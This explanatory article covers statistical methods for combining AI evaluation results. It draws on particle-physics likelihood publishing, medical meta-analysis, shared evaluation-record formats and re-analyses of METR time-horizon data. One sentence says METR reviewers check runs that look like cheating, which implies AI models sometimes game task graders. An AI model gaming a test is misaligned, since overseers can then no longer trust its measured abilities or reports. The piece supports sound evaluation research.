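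Physicists have not always reported statistical and systematic uncertainties separately. In *Reporting Results in High Energy Physics Publications*, Vischia (2020) criticises a guide from the BaBar experiment that advised researchers normally to quote only the total uncertainty. Vischia also found an ATLAS paper in which a band labelled "Uncertainty" showed the statistical uncertainty in about half the figures and the total in the others. Readers could tell which only from the captions.

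### The joint likelihood

A nuisance parameter represents a systematic uncertainty within the statistical model. In the grader example, let θ be the score that a perfect grader would give, and let g be the number of points that the real grader adds. The evaluators want to estimate θ, but the results depend on θ + g, so they can't distinguish a high θ from a high g using the scores alone.

Separate evidence about g is therefore necessary. Perhaps experts regraded a sample of answers and found that the grader was right on average, give or take 3 points. Physicists call this auxiliary data, and the part of the statistical model that describes it a constraint term. An evaluator may have private nuisance parameters too, such as the share of responses that its provider cut short. Write ν₁ and ν₂ for these, x for each evaluator's results and y for the auxiliary data. The joint likelihood is

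$$L(\theta,\nu_1,\nu_2,g) = \underbrace{p(x_1\mid\theta,\nu_1,g)\;p(x_2\mid\theta,\nu_2,g)}_{\text{results}}\;\underbrace{p(y_1\mid\nu_1)\;p(y_2\mid\nu_2)}_{\text{separate checks}}\;\underbrace{p(y_g\mid g)}_{\text{shared check}}.$$

The formula accounts for the correlation between the two results because both depend on the same g. With normal distributions and no private nuisance parameters, it gives the 3.3 points calculated above. It also works when the distributions are not normal.

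The last factor appears once because the experts checked the grader once. If each evaluator publishes a likelihood with that check already multiplied in, multiplying the two likelihoods counts the check twice, as if there had been two independent checks. The uncertainty about g falls from 3 points to 3/√2 = 2.1, and the combined standard error falls to √(2 + 4.5), or 2.5. This is the same wrong answer as before, even though the evaluators shared their likelihoods. Analysts can remove the extra factor only if they can see it as a separate term.

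An evaluator can also eliminate g before publishing by finding the best-fitting g for every value of θ, which gives a profile likelihood, a curve that depends only on θ. If the two evaluators report scores of 70% and 76%, multiplying their curves gives a peak at 73%. At that point, the first curve is based on the grader having taken off 2.1 points, and the second on the same grader having added 2.1.

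Cranmer and colleagues give both problems as reasons to publish the full statistical model with its terms kept separate. They say that any published likelihoods should accompany the model, not replace it.

Even with separate error terms, people have to agree on their names. Software will treat a single grader error as two independent errors if two files name it differently, and it will merge two different errors if the files give them the same name. *IRIS-HEP 2026 Statistical Ecosystem Blueprint White Paper* (Feickert and Galli, 2026) lists standard names for systematic uncertainties across experiments as an open problem in physics. In AI, a usable name would probably have to include the grading model's version and its prompt.

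### Why the likelihood is often not enough

As the first section showed, a p-value requires the probabilities of scores that did not occur, so it can depend on when the evaluator planned to stop testing. Suppose a model answers true/false questions, gets 9 right and 3 wrong, and we want to know whether it does better than guessing. If the evaluator had planned to ask 12 questions, a guessing model would get 9 or more right 7.3% of the time. If the evaluator had planned to stop at the third wrong answer, a guessing model would get 9 or more right before stopping 3.3% of the time. The likelihood is proportional to θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under both plans, where θ is the model's probability of answering a question correctly.

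Bayesian analysts accept that both designs lead to the same conclusion about θ. But for analysts who use p-values or confidence intervals, the two designs give results on different sides of the usual 0.05 threshold, and the likelihood doesn't show which design the evaluator used.

A full statistical model, unlike a likelihood alone, can also generate simulated results, which physicists call toys. An analyst can simulate thousands of evaluations with a known true score and count how often the 95% interval contains that score. This is the most direct check of the interval for small evaluations, where standard formulas are unreliable.

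The third use is changing part of the analysis. Cranmer and colleagues recommend publishing the observed data, the statistical model and, where relevant, whatever else others need to replace a component of the analysis. A physicist might replace the predicted signal of a new particle, and an AI researcher might replace the formula for the grader's mistakes after someone finds that the grader favours long answers.

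### How particle physics came to publish its models

Physicists agreed that experiments should report their likelihood functions long before they started doing so. In January 2000, 136 people attended a workshop on confidence limits at CERN. According to CERN Courier's *Physicists brim with confidence* (2000), the final session voted on the proposal and nobody opposed it.

Less than two years later, in the October 2001 talk *Minimum Bias Legacy of Search Results*, D'Agostini complained that this was still not standard. Experiments that looked for a new effect and found nothing normally published a limit, such as a 95% lower bound on some energy scale. D'Agostini had tried to combine dozens of these limits in 1990 and could not do it consistently. Physicists tended to quote the largest limit and ignore the rest, although the largest often came from a lucky fluctuation rather than the best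 experiment. By D'Agostini's calculation, one experiment had published an upper limit of 1.3 TeV as a lower limit.

Colleagues had given D'Agostini two reasons why experiments would never publish likelihoods. Publishing a whole curve is a bigger commitment than publishing one limit close to everyone else's, and specialists in combining results would lose a privileged position if any student could do it. D'Agostini hoped the real cause was inertia, but was also wary of "do it yourself" analysis, believing that only people who know a detector well can analyse its data sensibly. Publishing likelihoods was meant as a compromise, in which the experts analyse the data and everyone else can combine the results.

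Physicists searching for the Higgs boson had to combine results, because the evidence came from several kinds of decay. They built a file format, the RooWorkspace, that could store a whole statistical model, and for years they exchanged these files mostly within the large collaborations. *HS3* (Burgard, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes what still kept the models from being published in the late 2010s. The files were binary and tied to one software package, ROOT. The models had hundreds or thousands of nuisance parameters, and physicists worried that outsiders would misuse the models. After last-minute changes, a model also did not always match the equations in the paper.

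Around 2018, a Python package called pyhf made it possible to write a common class of models as readable text. ATLAS, one of the two largest experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), began releasing full models in this format in 2019. Burgard and colleagues report that theorists adopted the models enthusiastically and that feared problems, such as false discoveries through misuse, did not occur. Burgard's group has an interest in this account because it is promoting a successor format, but the reuse is easy to confirm. Butterworth, Kraml and colleagues (2025), in *Reinterpretation and preservation of data and analyses in HEP*, found that outside software was using 14 of the 16 published models from searches for supersymmetry, a proposed family of new particles.

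Physicists now use four main formats:

| Format | What it stores | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| RooWorkspace | Almost any model, as a binary file | Needs ROOT and any custom code used to build the model |
| pyhf JSON | Model and data in one text file | Covers only models built from histograms |
| CMS datacards | Text files that configure the likelihood | Need Combine, the CMS experiment's software |
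| HS3 | A text description of almost any model, with its data | New, and few tools fully support it |

Cranmer and colleagues made the full scientific case for publishing statistical models in 2021, when ATLAS had published eight. In December 2023 CMS, the other large LHC experiment, decided to release the statistical models of all future analyses by default. It said the obstacle had been technical, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Cranmer and colleagues point out that a 2012 set of recommendations had already called for publishing RooWorkspaces or something similar, and that RooWorkspaces were still worth publishing despite their faults. The first model CMS released was the one behind its 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson. A typical recent release, CMS (2026), contains the model for one measurement, a list of names for the systematic uncertainties and the commands that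 reproduce the main results.

Butterworth and colleagues counted 41 full statistical models on the database HEPData and the ATLAS website in early 2025, including 21 from studies of the top quark. The total must be higher now. CMS also publishes models, and Burgard and colleagues cite 14 ATLAS analyses published in the HS3 format. Full models still cover a small share of the field's output, since HEPData alone holds more than 10,000 records. In June 2026, *Accelerating Discovery* (2026) described the lack of full models as the main obstacle to reinterpreting results.

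Simpler data are incomplete too. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of LHC Exotic Physics Results* (2026) required the numbers behind the plots in 55 papers. HEPData had records for 42 of the papers but numbers for only 53% of the CMS plots, and many of those had different labels in HEPData than in the papers. Such material is hard to recover later because the students and postdocs who did the analysis have often left. Butterworth and colleagues report that ATLAS and CMS can no longer reproduce some of their own searches.

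### Pooling patients and pooling averages

Medical researchers face a similar choice when several trials have tested the same treatment. They can either average the published results or ask the trial teams for each patient's record and analyse the records together.

Lin and Zeng (2010), in *On the relative efficiency of using summary statistics versus individual-level data in meta-analysis*, proved that in large samples, combining the averages from each trial can be as precise as analysing the individual-level data. This holds when the treatment effect is the same in every trial, the nuisance parameters differ between trials, and each trial estimated its effect by maximum likelihood. AI evaluations that share a grader or a set of questions don't meet the second condition.

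*Meta-analysis of the literature or of individual patient data* (Stewart and Parmar, 1993) compared the two methods on trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer. Published results from 788 patients gave an estimated survival improvement of 7.5 percentage points (p = 0.027), while individual records from 1,329 patients gave 2.5 points (p = 0.30). Much of the difference arose because the records included unpublished trials, patients left out of the publications, and a longer follow-up. The example therefore shows the risk of selective publication as much as the risk of relying on averages.

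Data on individual patients can also show who benefits most from a treatment. Berlin, Santanna and colleagues (2002), in *Individual patient- versus group-level data meta-regressions for the investigation of treatment effect modifiers*, studied 628 kidney transplant patients in five trials of a treatment to prevent organ failure. The individual records showed that the treatment worked better in patients with high levels of certain antibodies, but several analyses of the trial averages missed this.

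The same can easily happen in AI. Suppose a search tool raises scores by 20 points on questions about recent events and has no effect on other questions, and questions about recent events make up 30% of each of three tests. All three evaluators will report an average gain of 6 points, and readers won't be able to tell from these averages that the tool doesn't help with most questions.

When the trials disagree, medical statisticians often use a random-effects average, which adds an estimate of the variation between trials to each trial's variance. For example, if the two GPQA Diamond scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65% and 55%, each had a standard error of 3 points, their inverse-variance average would be 60%, with a standard error of 2.1 points. The standard error would be the same if both evaluators had reported 60%. A common random-effects formula also gives 60%, but with a standard error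 of 5 points, which better reflects the 10-point gap between the scores. It doesn't explain why they differ, and two results are far too few to estimate the variation well.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines AI benchmarks using only summary scores. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, introduced in 2025, puts models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. It uses the two-parameter formula from item response theory, but treats a whole benchmark as if it were a single item:

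$$\text{score}_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model m, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark b, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. The software fits these values to the published scores, with a penalty that discourages extreme values. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

This is a reasonable way to use the available data. Most developers of commercial models do not publish item-level results, and no evaluator has run every model on every benchmark. If two models have no benchmark in common, the index can still compare them through other models that were tested on both models' benchmarks. But the method makes several assumptions that others could check if they had item-level data.

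It assumes that one number describes a model. Like CAISI's scale in the previous section, that number depends on the mix of benchmarks, in this case how many tests of each kind the collection contains.

It also assumes that scores on a benchmark follow an S-shaped curve with one slope. Suppose half of a test's questions have difficulty −2 on the log-odds scale and half have difficulty 2. Models with abilities of 0, 2 and 4 would score 50%, 74% and 94%. Going from 0 to 2 raises the log-odds of the average score by 1.1, and going from 2 to 4 raises it by 1.7. No single slope fits both steps, even though every question follows the formula exactly.

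The index requires scores from different evaluators to be interchangeable, because it has no term for the harness. If one harness gives a model 65% on a benchmark and another gives it 55%, the difference ends up in the model's estimated capability or in the leftover error.

Finally, the reasons scores are missing must be unrelated to how well the model did. If a developer has two equally good benchmarks, each with a chance error of 5 points, and publishes only the better result, the published score is on average 2.8 points too high. The index can't correct for this because the other score is unpublished.

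These assumptions probably matter little when comparing models released two years apart, where the gap is large on nearly every test, but they matter much more when two models are a point or two apart. CAISI ran the evaluations behind its own scale, so it could in principle check its formula against individual tasks.

### Where the comparison with physics fails

Two evaluations of an AI model may measure different things, as LLaMA 65B's conflicting MMLU scores showed, whereas physicists who combine two measurements of the Higgs boson's mass know that there is one mass. Using the same θ in both factors of the joint likelihood assumes that the two evaluations measure the same thing, and that assumption needs evidence. It may well be false for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two GPQA Diamond scores.

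Physicists also start with a theory that predicts what a detector should record, and they use separate measurements to calibrate the detector. AI evaluators have no comparable theory of why a model answers a question correctly. Many graders have never been carefully checked against human experts, so the constraint term for a grader's errors would have to be partly a guess. Physics has this problem too. Grosso and colleagues note that the uncertainty of theoretical predictions has no clear statistical interpretation, though physicists still write it as a nuisance parameter.

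The two large LHC experiments record different collisions, so their chance errors are independent. But AI evaluators mostly reuse the same public questions, which makes comparisons between models more precise but combined estimates less precise than they appear. Publishing collision data also doesn't affect later collisions, whereas published test questions may end up in a future model's training data.

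Shared methods pose a similar dilemma in both fields. Vischia wants ATLAS and CMS to use the same simulation software, because otherwise nobody can tell a real disagreement from a difference between simulations. The opposing argument is that separate choices provide an independent check. Vischia answers that each experiment can run several simulations itself. AI evaluators could similarly grade a sample of answers with two or three graders, which would take little extra work and let them estimate the 3 points in the shared-grader example.

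Combining results is in some ways easier for AI than for particle physics. Galli (2026), in *Status and Prospects of the HEP Statistical Inference Ecosystem*, reports that the CMS model for the Higgs discovery had about 800 parameters and that a recent combination had more than 10,000. Feickert and Galli add that the calculations for that combination took about two weeks on a computing cluster, whereas the mixed models in the previous section typically run on one computer. An evaluator can often rerun someone else's badly documented test until the developer retires the model, but nobody can cheaply repeat a collider experiment. Physicists also had to invent formats for models with thousands of interlocking parts, while most AI evaluations could start with a table of scores and one line of code.

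## Shared formats and repositories for evaluation records

An analyst can easily work with one evaluator's table of scores. Joining tables from two evaluators is much harder, even when both have published everything, because each harness lays out its logs in its own way:

| Harness | What it saves | How it reports a score |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | One log per evaluation | One value per metric, with the standard error listed as another metric |
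| HELM | Up to five files, for the settings, the responses, the test's name, the item scores and the averages | A mean, or a sum and a count |
| LM Evaluation Harness | One file of averages, plus a file of responses for each task if the evaluator asked for it | A value under a label such as "exact_match,none" |

After writing a program to read each layout, the analyst still has to match the contents. One source may call a model "gpt-4" and another "OpenAI GPT-4". HELM numbers items by their position in the test, so item 17 is the same question in two logs only if the software put the questions in the same order both times. The analyst also has to check whether higher scores are better, as on a test of working code, or worse, as on a measure of toxic language.

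Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public repository that addresses these problems. EvalEval, a coalition of researchers from universities and companies, launched it in February 2026. To design it, Batzner and colleagues collected detailed feedback from about 40 researchers and looser comments from about 110 more. They included a field only if someone already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and others could be expected to supply it. Anything else goes into free-form notes. Every Eval Ever groups results by the evaluation that produced them, whereas OpenEval groups responses by item.

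### What a record contains

Each record covers one evaluation of one model. If a university group uses Inspect to test OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on GPQA Diamond and wants to share the results, its record has four blocks of information and an optional file of item-level data.

The source block records who produced the result and whether they were the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor. It also records whether the result came from an evaluation log or was copied from a paper or leaderboard. A separate field gives the name and version of the harness, so a reader can see that LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores came from different software.

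The model block identifies the model in the form developer/name, here `openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`. It also names the company that served the model, or the software that ran it if the evaluator used their own computers. Providers can cut responses short or ignore settings, so a reader may need this information to explain an odd score.

The settings block holds the temperature, the limit on response length and similar choices. For agents, it can also hold the tools, the limits on time or steps, and the isolated environment the agent worked in. If the contributor doesn't know a setting, the field stays empty, because defaults differ between harnesses and a filled-in default could be wrong.

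The results block has one entry per metric. Each entry gives the score, its possible range, whether lower is better and, where available, a standard error or confidence interval. If a language model graded the answers, the entry can name that model and include its prompt. Readers can then see when two evaluations share a grader, but the record doesn't show how large the grader's errors are.

The item-level file has one line per item, with the prompt, the correct answer, the response, the score and any error message. For agents, it contains the full exchange, including tool calls. The main record stores the file's row count and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

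Each line also carries a similar code, called a hash, which the software computes from the text of the prompt and the correct answer. Two evaluators who used the same prompt can match items by hash even if their numbering differs. But the HELM converter computes the hash from the complete prompt, so the same question with different instructions gets a different hash. Someone comparing models across harnesses might still have to match the questions by hand.

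### From a harness log to the repository

A converter fills in the fields for the university group, copying the start time, software version, settings and scores from the Inspect log. The log might call the model `openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini`, after the route through which the group accessed it. The converter replaces that name with the exact model version recorded in the saved responses. It also attaches Inspect's standard error to the accuracy score.

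For each item, the converter uses Inspect's combined score if there is one, and the individual score otherwise. If the group made four runs per item, this may hide how much the results varied between runs. Anyone who wants to separate that variation from differences between items, as NIST does, may need the original log.

The converter gives the record a random identifier and writes the files. The group uploads them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a proposed change to the repository. A validator checks that the required fields are present, each value has the right type, and any file mentioned in the record exists. It also warns about probable duplicates. A maintainer reviews the proposal and adds it to the repository. These checks mostly concern the form of the record, so a mistyped score could easily get through.

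The other two converters involve more guesswork. HELM's averages are in an optional file, and without it the record may have no overall score. The converter for the LM Evaluation Harness creates a separate record for each task and works out the model's name from a string of settings. If it finds no numeric score for an item, it enters zero and marks the answer as wrong, so a failed calculation looks like a wrong answer. Users could tell the two apart by checking the harness's own figures for the item, which the converter also saves.

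Volunteers have written more converters for public leaderboards, which mostly provide overall scores. Work on the Inspect side is also continuing through a collaboration between UK AISI and EvalEval, described in *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026).

Few people choosing a model will search a repository of data files. EvalEval's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that puts a score on the model's Hugging Face page, with a link to the full record. The tool first checks the scores already on the page and flags any that conflict. It handles four benchmarks so far: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam.

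### Separate identifiers and incomplete records

Each record has a random identifier. Evaluators rarely report every setting, so identifiers built from the model, benchmark and settings could be the same for two different evaluations. With random identifiers, both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores stay in the repository. Nobody can overwrite a record, so a contributor corrects an error by adding a new record and marking the old one as superseded. Researchers can then still repeat earlier analyses. If two parties dispute a score, the maintainers label the dispute and keep both versions. No such dispute had arisen when Batzner and colleagues described these rules.

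The drawback is that analysts have to remove duplicates themselves. If a leaderboard copies a score from a paper and both versions enter the repository, an analyst who treats them as independent will get a standard error that is too small. The readable label that accompanies the random identifier doesn't help much. It includes the record's creation time, so submitting the same result twice produces two labels. Contributors raised this problem in EvalEval's *Review summary*, a list of comments on the format from July 2026.

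The repository also accepts incomplete records. A contributor must identify the model, source, dataset and metric, and give a score, but can leave out every setting and enter the harness as "unknown". Reuel and colleagues found that very few public results come with every basic setting, so a stricter rule would have excluded nearly all of them. But a record's inclusion in the repository does not show that its score can be compared with any other.

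### What the repository holds

In May 2026, the repository held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, which had arrived in 31 formats. The number of distinct models is probably lower, because the list of most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604, as well as an entry for "Human".

About 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for reading research papers, and another 12% from Hugging Face. Batzner and colleagues measured how often contributors had filled in certain fields, giving each of the 31 formats equal weight:

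| Field | Average share of results with an entry |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Address of the source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of items behind the uncertainty | 30% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Limit on response length | 23% |

These averages make the collection look more complete than it is, because a format with a few dozen results counts as much as alphaXiv, which has more than 160,000. When every result counts equally, the platform is missing or unknown in 98% of cases, and only 563 results name OpenAI or Anthropic as the platform. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* mixes the two kinds of average, reporting that the platform is given 2% of the time (counting results equally) and the temperature less than 25% of the time (counting formats equally). Counted by result, the temperature figure is probably much lower,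 as it was in Reuel and colleagues' analysis of results from the same repository.

Batzner and colleagues estimate that producing all these results again would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending on the price of the model. They assume 1,000 items per evaluation, with 100 tokens in each prompt and 20 in each answer. Current models often write thousands of tokens before answering, so repeating the newer evaluations would cost more. Repeating an evaluation also produces settings and transcripts, which a score copied from a paper lacks, so reusing the records saves that money only for people who need just the score.

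### Rerunning HELM benchmarks

The item-level files are the more valuable part of the repository. For example, Batzner and colleagues used them to compare HELM's official results with their own rerun. They ran three older open-weight models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks. They then converted both sets of logs to the shared format, matched the items by hash, and counted how often the two scores for an item were the same. This gave 42 comparisons, one for each model on each benchmark.

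Three of the 42 had no items in common. All three involved Entity Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same product. Both sets of logs had 1,000 items with identical numbering, but the questions were different. HELM builds this test by merging two lists of products and drawing a random sample, always with the same starting number for the random draw. A newer version of pandas, a Python library for handling tables, returned the merged rows in a different order, so the same draw picked different products. Matching by item number would have compared answers to unrelated questions without any warning.

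The largest disagreement among the other 39 was for Pythia on a test of reasoning from simple facts and rules. The official log contained only empty answers, all scored zero, because each response began with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop. The official run used the provider Together AI. When the team ran the model with Hugging Face's software, the answers were not empty, and some were right. Pythia's official score on this test therefore reflects a serving problem, and comparisons between models that rely on it are misleading.

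On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. Here the settings allowed randomness, with a temperature of 1 and five responses per question. If a model has probability p of succeeding on an item in each of two independent evaluations, the scores agree when both succeed or both fail, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaged over items, this becomes

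$$\text{agreement} = \bar{p}^{2} + (1-\bar{p})^{2} + 2\,\text{Var}(p),$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average chance of success and Var(p) measures how much that chance differs between items. A 4% chance on every item would give 92% agreement. So would an average chance of 10% with a variance of 0.05, because items that the model nearly always gets right or wrong produce more agreement.

The formula shows that randomness could account for the 8% of scores that differed, but not that it did. The official log stored only one response per question and the new one stored five, which would also create some disagreement. Comparing a second local run with the first would show how much disagreement randomness causes.

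Several other comparisons did not fully agree, for reasons the team couldn't identify. They involved real changes in answers, mostly from Pythia, and the cause might be a different copy of the model, a different numerical precision or different software. The team could locate all these problems using the shared format, but had to go back to HELM's own files and source code to explain them.

### Fitting a statistical model to the item-level data

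Batzner and colleagues also fitted the one-parameter version of item response theory to three sets of item-level results in the repository:

| Test | Items | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 69 |
| JudgeBench, a test of models as graders | 350 | 55 |
| Wordle Arena, based on the word game | 63 | 46 |

They found that the Wordle items were generally harder and varied more in difficulty, and suggested that GPQA may soon stop distinguishing between models while Wordle Arena still does. The team fitted each test separately, although the paper presents this as an analysis across datasets. Each fit has its own zero point, which depends on the models included, so "harder" means harder for those 46 models. Putting all three tests on one scale would require a group of models that had taken all of them, listed under the same names each time.

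Another analysis looked at the cost of AI agents. On CocoaBench, two scaffolds running GPT-5.4 both solved 45.1% of tasks, but Codex cost about $0.70 per task and OpenClaw about $1.00. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, the better scaffold depended on the model. Claude Code scored 77.8% to CORE-Agent's 42.2% with Claude Opus 4.5, but 42.2% to CORE-Agent's 51.1% with Opus 4.1.

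The percentages fit a test of 45 tasks, so the gaps are 16 tasks and 4 tasks. Whichever tasks each agent solved, the 16-task gap is statistically significant (p at most about 0.01) and the 4-task gap is not. The claim that the better scaffold depends on the model therefore rests on one statistically significant result and one that may be chance. Each comparison uses figures from a single leaderboard, so it did not require a shared repository, though the format did keep the costs next to the scores.

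### Evaluation Cards

Readers of the repository have to decide for themselves which records belong together. Evaluation Cards, a website from the same coalition, does part of this for them but runs no evaluations itself. According to EvalEval's *What Evaluation Cards is built on*, it combines the Every Eval Ever records with benchmark descriptions that another project, Auto-BenchmarkCards, generates automatically. It also adds facts about the models, such as their release dates.

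The first step is to map the different names for a model or benchmark to one identifier, which requires judgement. Reuel and colleagues give "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as examples of names for one model, but only the second specifies a version. If a developer changes the model behind an undated name, results for two different models could end up under one identifier.

Evaluation Cards replaces the usual combination of model, benchmark and score with a path of up to five levels. For example, the path for GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH lists the family of tests (MATH), the collection (published by the company Artificial Analysis), the benchmark (MATH-500), the set of questions (advanced mathematics) and the metric (accuracy). The path shows that the score covers only part of one version of the test.

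For each result or benchmark, the site calculates four signals:

1. Reproducibility lists the missing settings. It checks the temperature and the limit on response length, and for agents also the harness, the plan and the limits on the run.
2. Completeness gives the share of 28 documentation fields that have an entry.
3. Provenance shows whether the developer or someone else reported the result, and any risks associated with the benchmark.
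4. Comparability flags results that differ by more than 5% between evaluators or setups, and shows which settings differed.

The typical benchmark had entries for only 10.7% of the documentation fields. Some of this gap comes from the site's own sources, because only 211 of its 635 benchmarks had a matching automatic description. More worryingly, scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model. The threshold does not account for chance, and small tests will exceed it more often than large ones, so some of the 94 differences are probably harmless, and readers could find out which if they had item-level scores.

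The site doesn't fill in missing values, and EvalEval keeps dated versions so that researchers can repeat an analysis on the same data. EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* gives more recent figures for 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, of which 78% lack at least one item about the setup. This is lower than the 96.5% that Reuel and colleagues reported, but the two percentages may not measure the same thing because the site now groups the settings under different headings and covers more results.

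### Gaps in the format

The Every Eval Ever format has no field for a statistical model. The version that Batzner and colleagues describe, 0.2.2, was still the one under review in July 2026. It has fields for a standard error or a confidence interval, but not for the formula behind them, the priors, the excluded items or the uncertainty that two results share. Contributors can't add their own top-level fields, because the validator rejects any that the format doesn't define. They could link to their code in the free-form notes, but other people's software would have no reliable way to find it. New versions can add fields without changing old records, so a later one could include a standard place for the formula and code.

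Some of the 79 open comments in the July review concern basic matters. The format doesn't mark whether a score covers one test or averages several. HELM's "Mean win rate" looks like a result on a single benchmark, and one contributor had to write rules to guess which was which. An analyst who missed the difference would count the same evidence twice, once in the average and once in its parts. Contributors also disagree about how to label the relationship between evaluator and developer when a website republishes someone else's score. The format doesn't yet fit systems that pass work between several models, and it only partly covers tests that involve images or ask people to vote for the better of two answers.

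The coalition can't make anyone contribute. People who submit data get public credit, and substantial contributors can become co-authors of the papers that accompany releases. An organisation that submits results through its own Hugging Face account also gets a mark showing that the figures came directly from it. These are reasonable incentives for academics and small developers, but a large developer can already publish its scores in a launch announcement. Only the evaluator can supply most of the settings and item-level results the format can hold.

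## How outsiders re-analysed METR's time-horizon data

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, publishes a chart that many people use to judge how fast AI is improving. Each recent point on the chart summarises about a thousand runs of one AI model as a single number. METR has put the results of those runs on GitHub, along with the code that turns them into the chart. Statisticians, forecasters and critics have since re-analysed the data, and METR staff have publicly answered some of them.

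### How METR calculates a time horizon

The chart first appeared in March 2025, in Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AI models are usually several times faster than a person on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

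The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people between a second and 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

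METR runs each AI model on every task several times. A March 2026 note by Alexander Barry for METR said this was usually eight times, but METR's live chart page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, now says six. A program marks each run as a pass or fail, and reviewers check any run that looks like cheating.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve to each AI model's results. If h is the model's time horizon and t is the human time for a task, the curve sets the odds of success at

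$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The slope β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. For an AI model with a horizon of one hour, the curve gives these success rates:

| Human time for the task | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |

METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success. The odds of success there are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. If h is one hour, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes at a slope of 1 but less than 4 minutes at a slope of 0.5. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.86.

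The fitting program finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get the confidence interval, it resamples families, tasks and runs at random many times and refits the curve each time. METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In the original fit, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

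### What METR released and what it held back

Each row of the public data describes one run and gives the AI model, the task, the result and how long the task takes humans. The `human_source` field shows whether that time came from people who did the task or from an estimate. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, it put the data for both the old and new versions in the repository.

METR kept most of the tasks private, which limits contamination. The wording and solutions are public for only 34 of the 228 tasks: 1 of the 66 shortest, 28 of the 157 from a collection called HCAST, and all 5 from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Outsiders also get only one human time per task, not the separate times behind it, so they can't tell from the data whether three people took about an hour each or one took ten minutes and another six hours.

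### How fast the horizon is growing

METR estimates each AI model's horizon separately and then fits the trend. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Moss instead used item response theory to fit one Bayesian model to all the results at once. In this statistical model, a task's difficulty tends to rise with the logarithm of the time humans take but can be higher or lower than that time predicts, and the AI models' abilities follow a trend over time.

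Moss tried four shapes for that trend: a straight line in ability, which means that the horizon grows exponentially; a quadratic and a power law, which both allow growth to accelerate; and a curve that levels off. All four fitted the existing results about equally well but produced very different forecasts. The table gives the average forecasts, with 95% intervals, for when the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project's forecast of when AI could automate coding.

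| Shape of the trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that the curved trends would probably fit the early years badly. Moss had thought the repository lacked the older results, but they were in the folder for the previous version. When these were included, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although none matched a bend in the trend around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

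METR keeps the exponential trend on its chart. In its 2025 paper, it found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also points out that a levelling-off curve fitted before any slowdown has begun can have almost any ceiling. The exponential is a reasonable summary of the past, but it doesn't help anyone predict when the horizon will reach 125 years, because that date depends mainly on which curve shape the forecaster thought plausible beforehand.

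Even the exponential trend has no single growth rate. METR published doubling times for several choices of tasks and starting dates:

| Tasks | AI models released since | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 2019 | 196 days |
| Original suite | 2023 | 165 days |
| New suite | 2023 | 131 days |
| Original suite | 2024 | 109 days |
| New suite | 2024 | 89 days |

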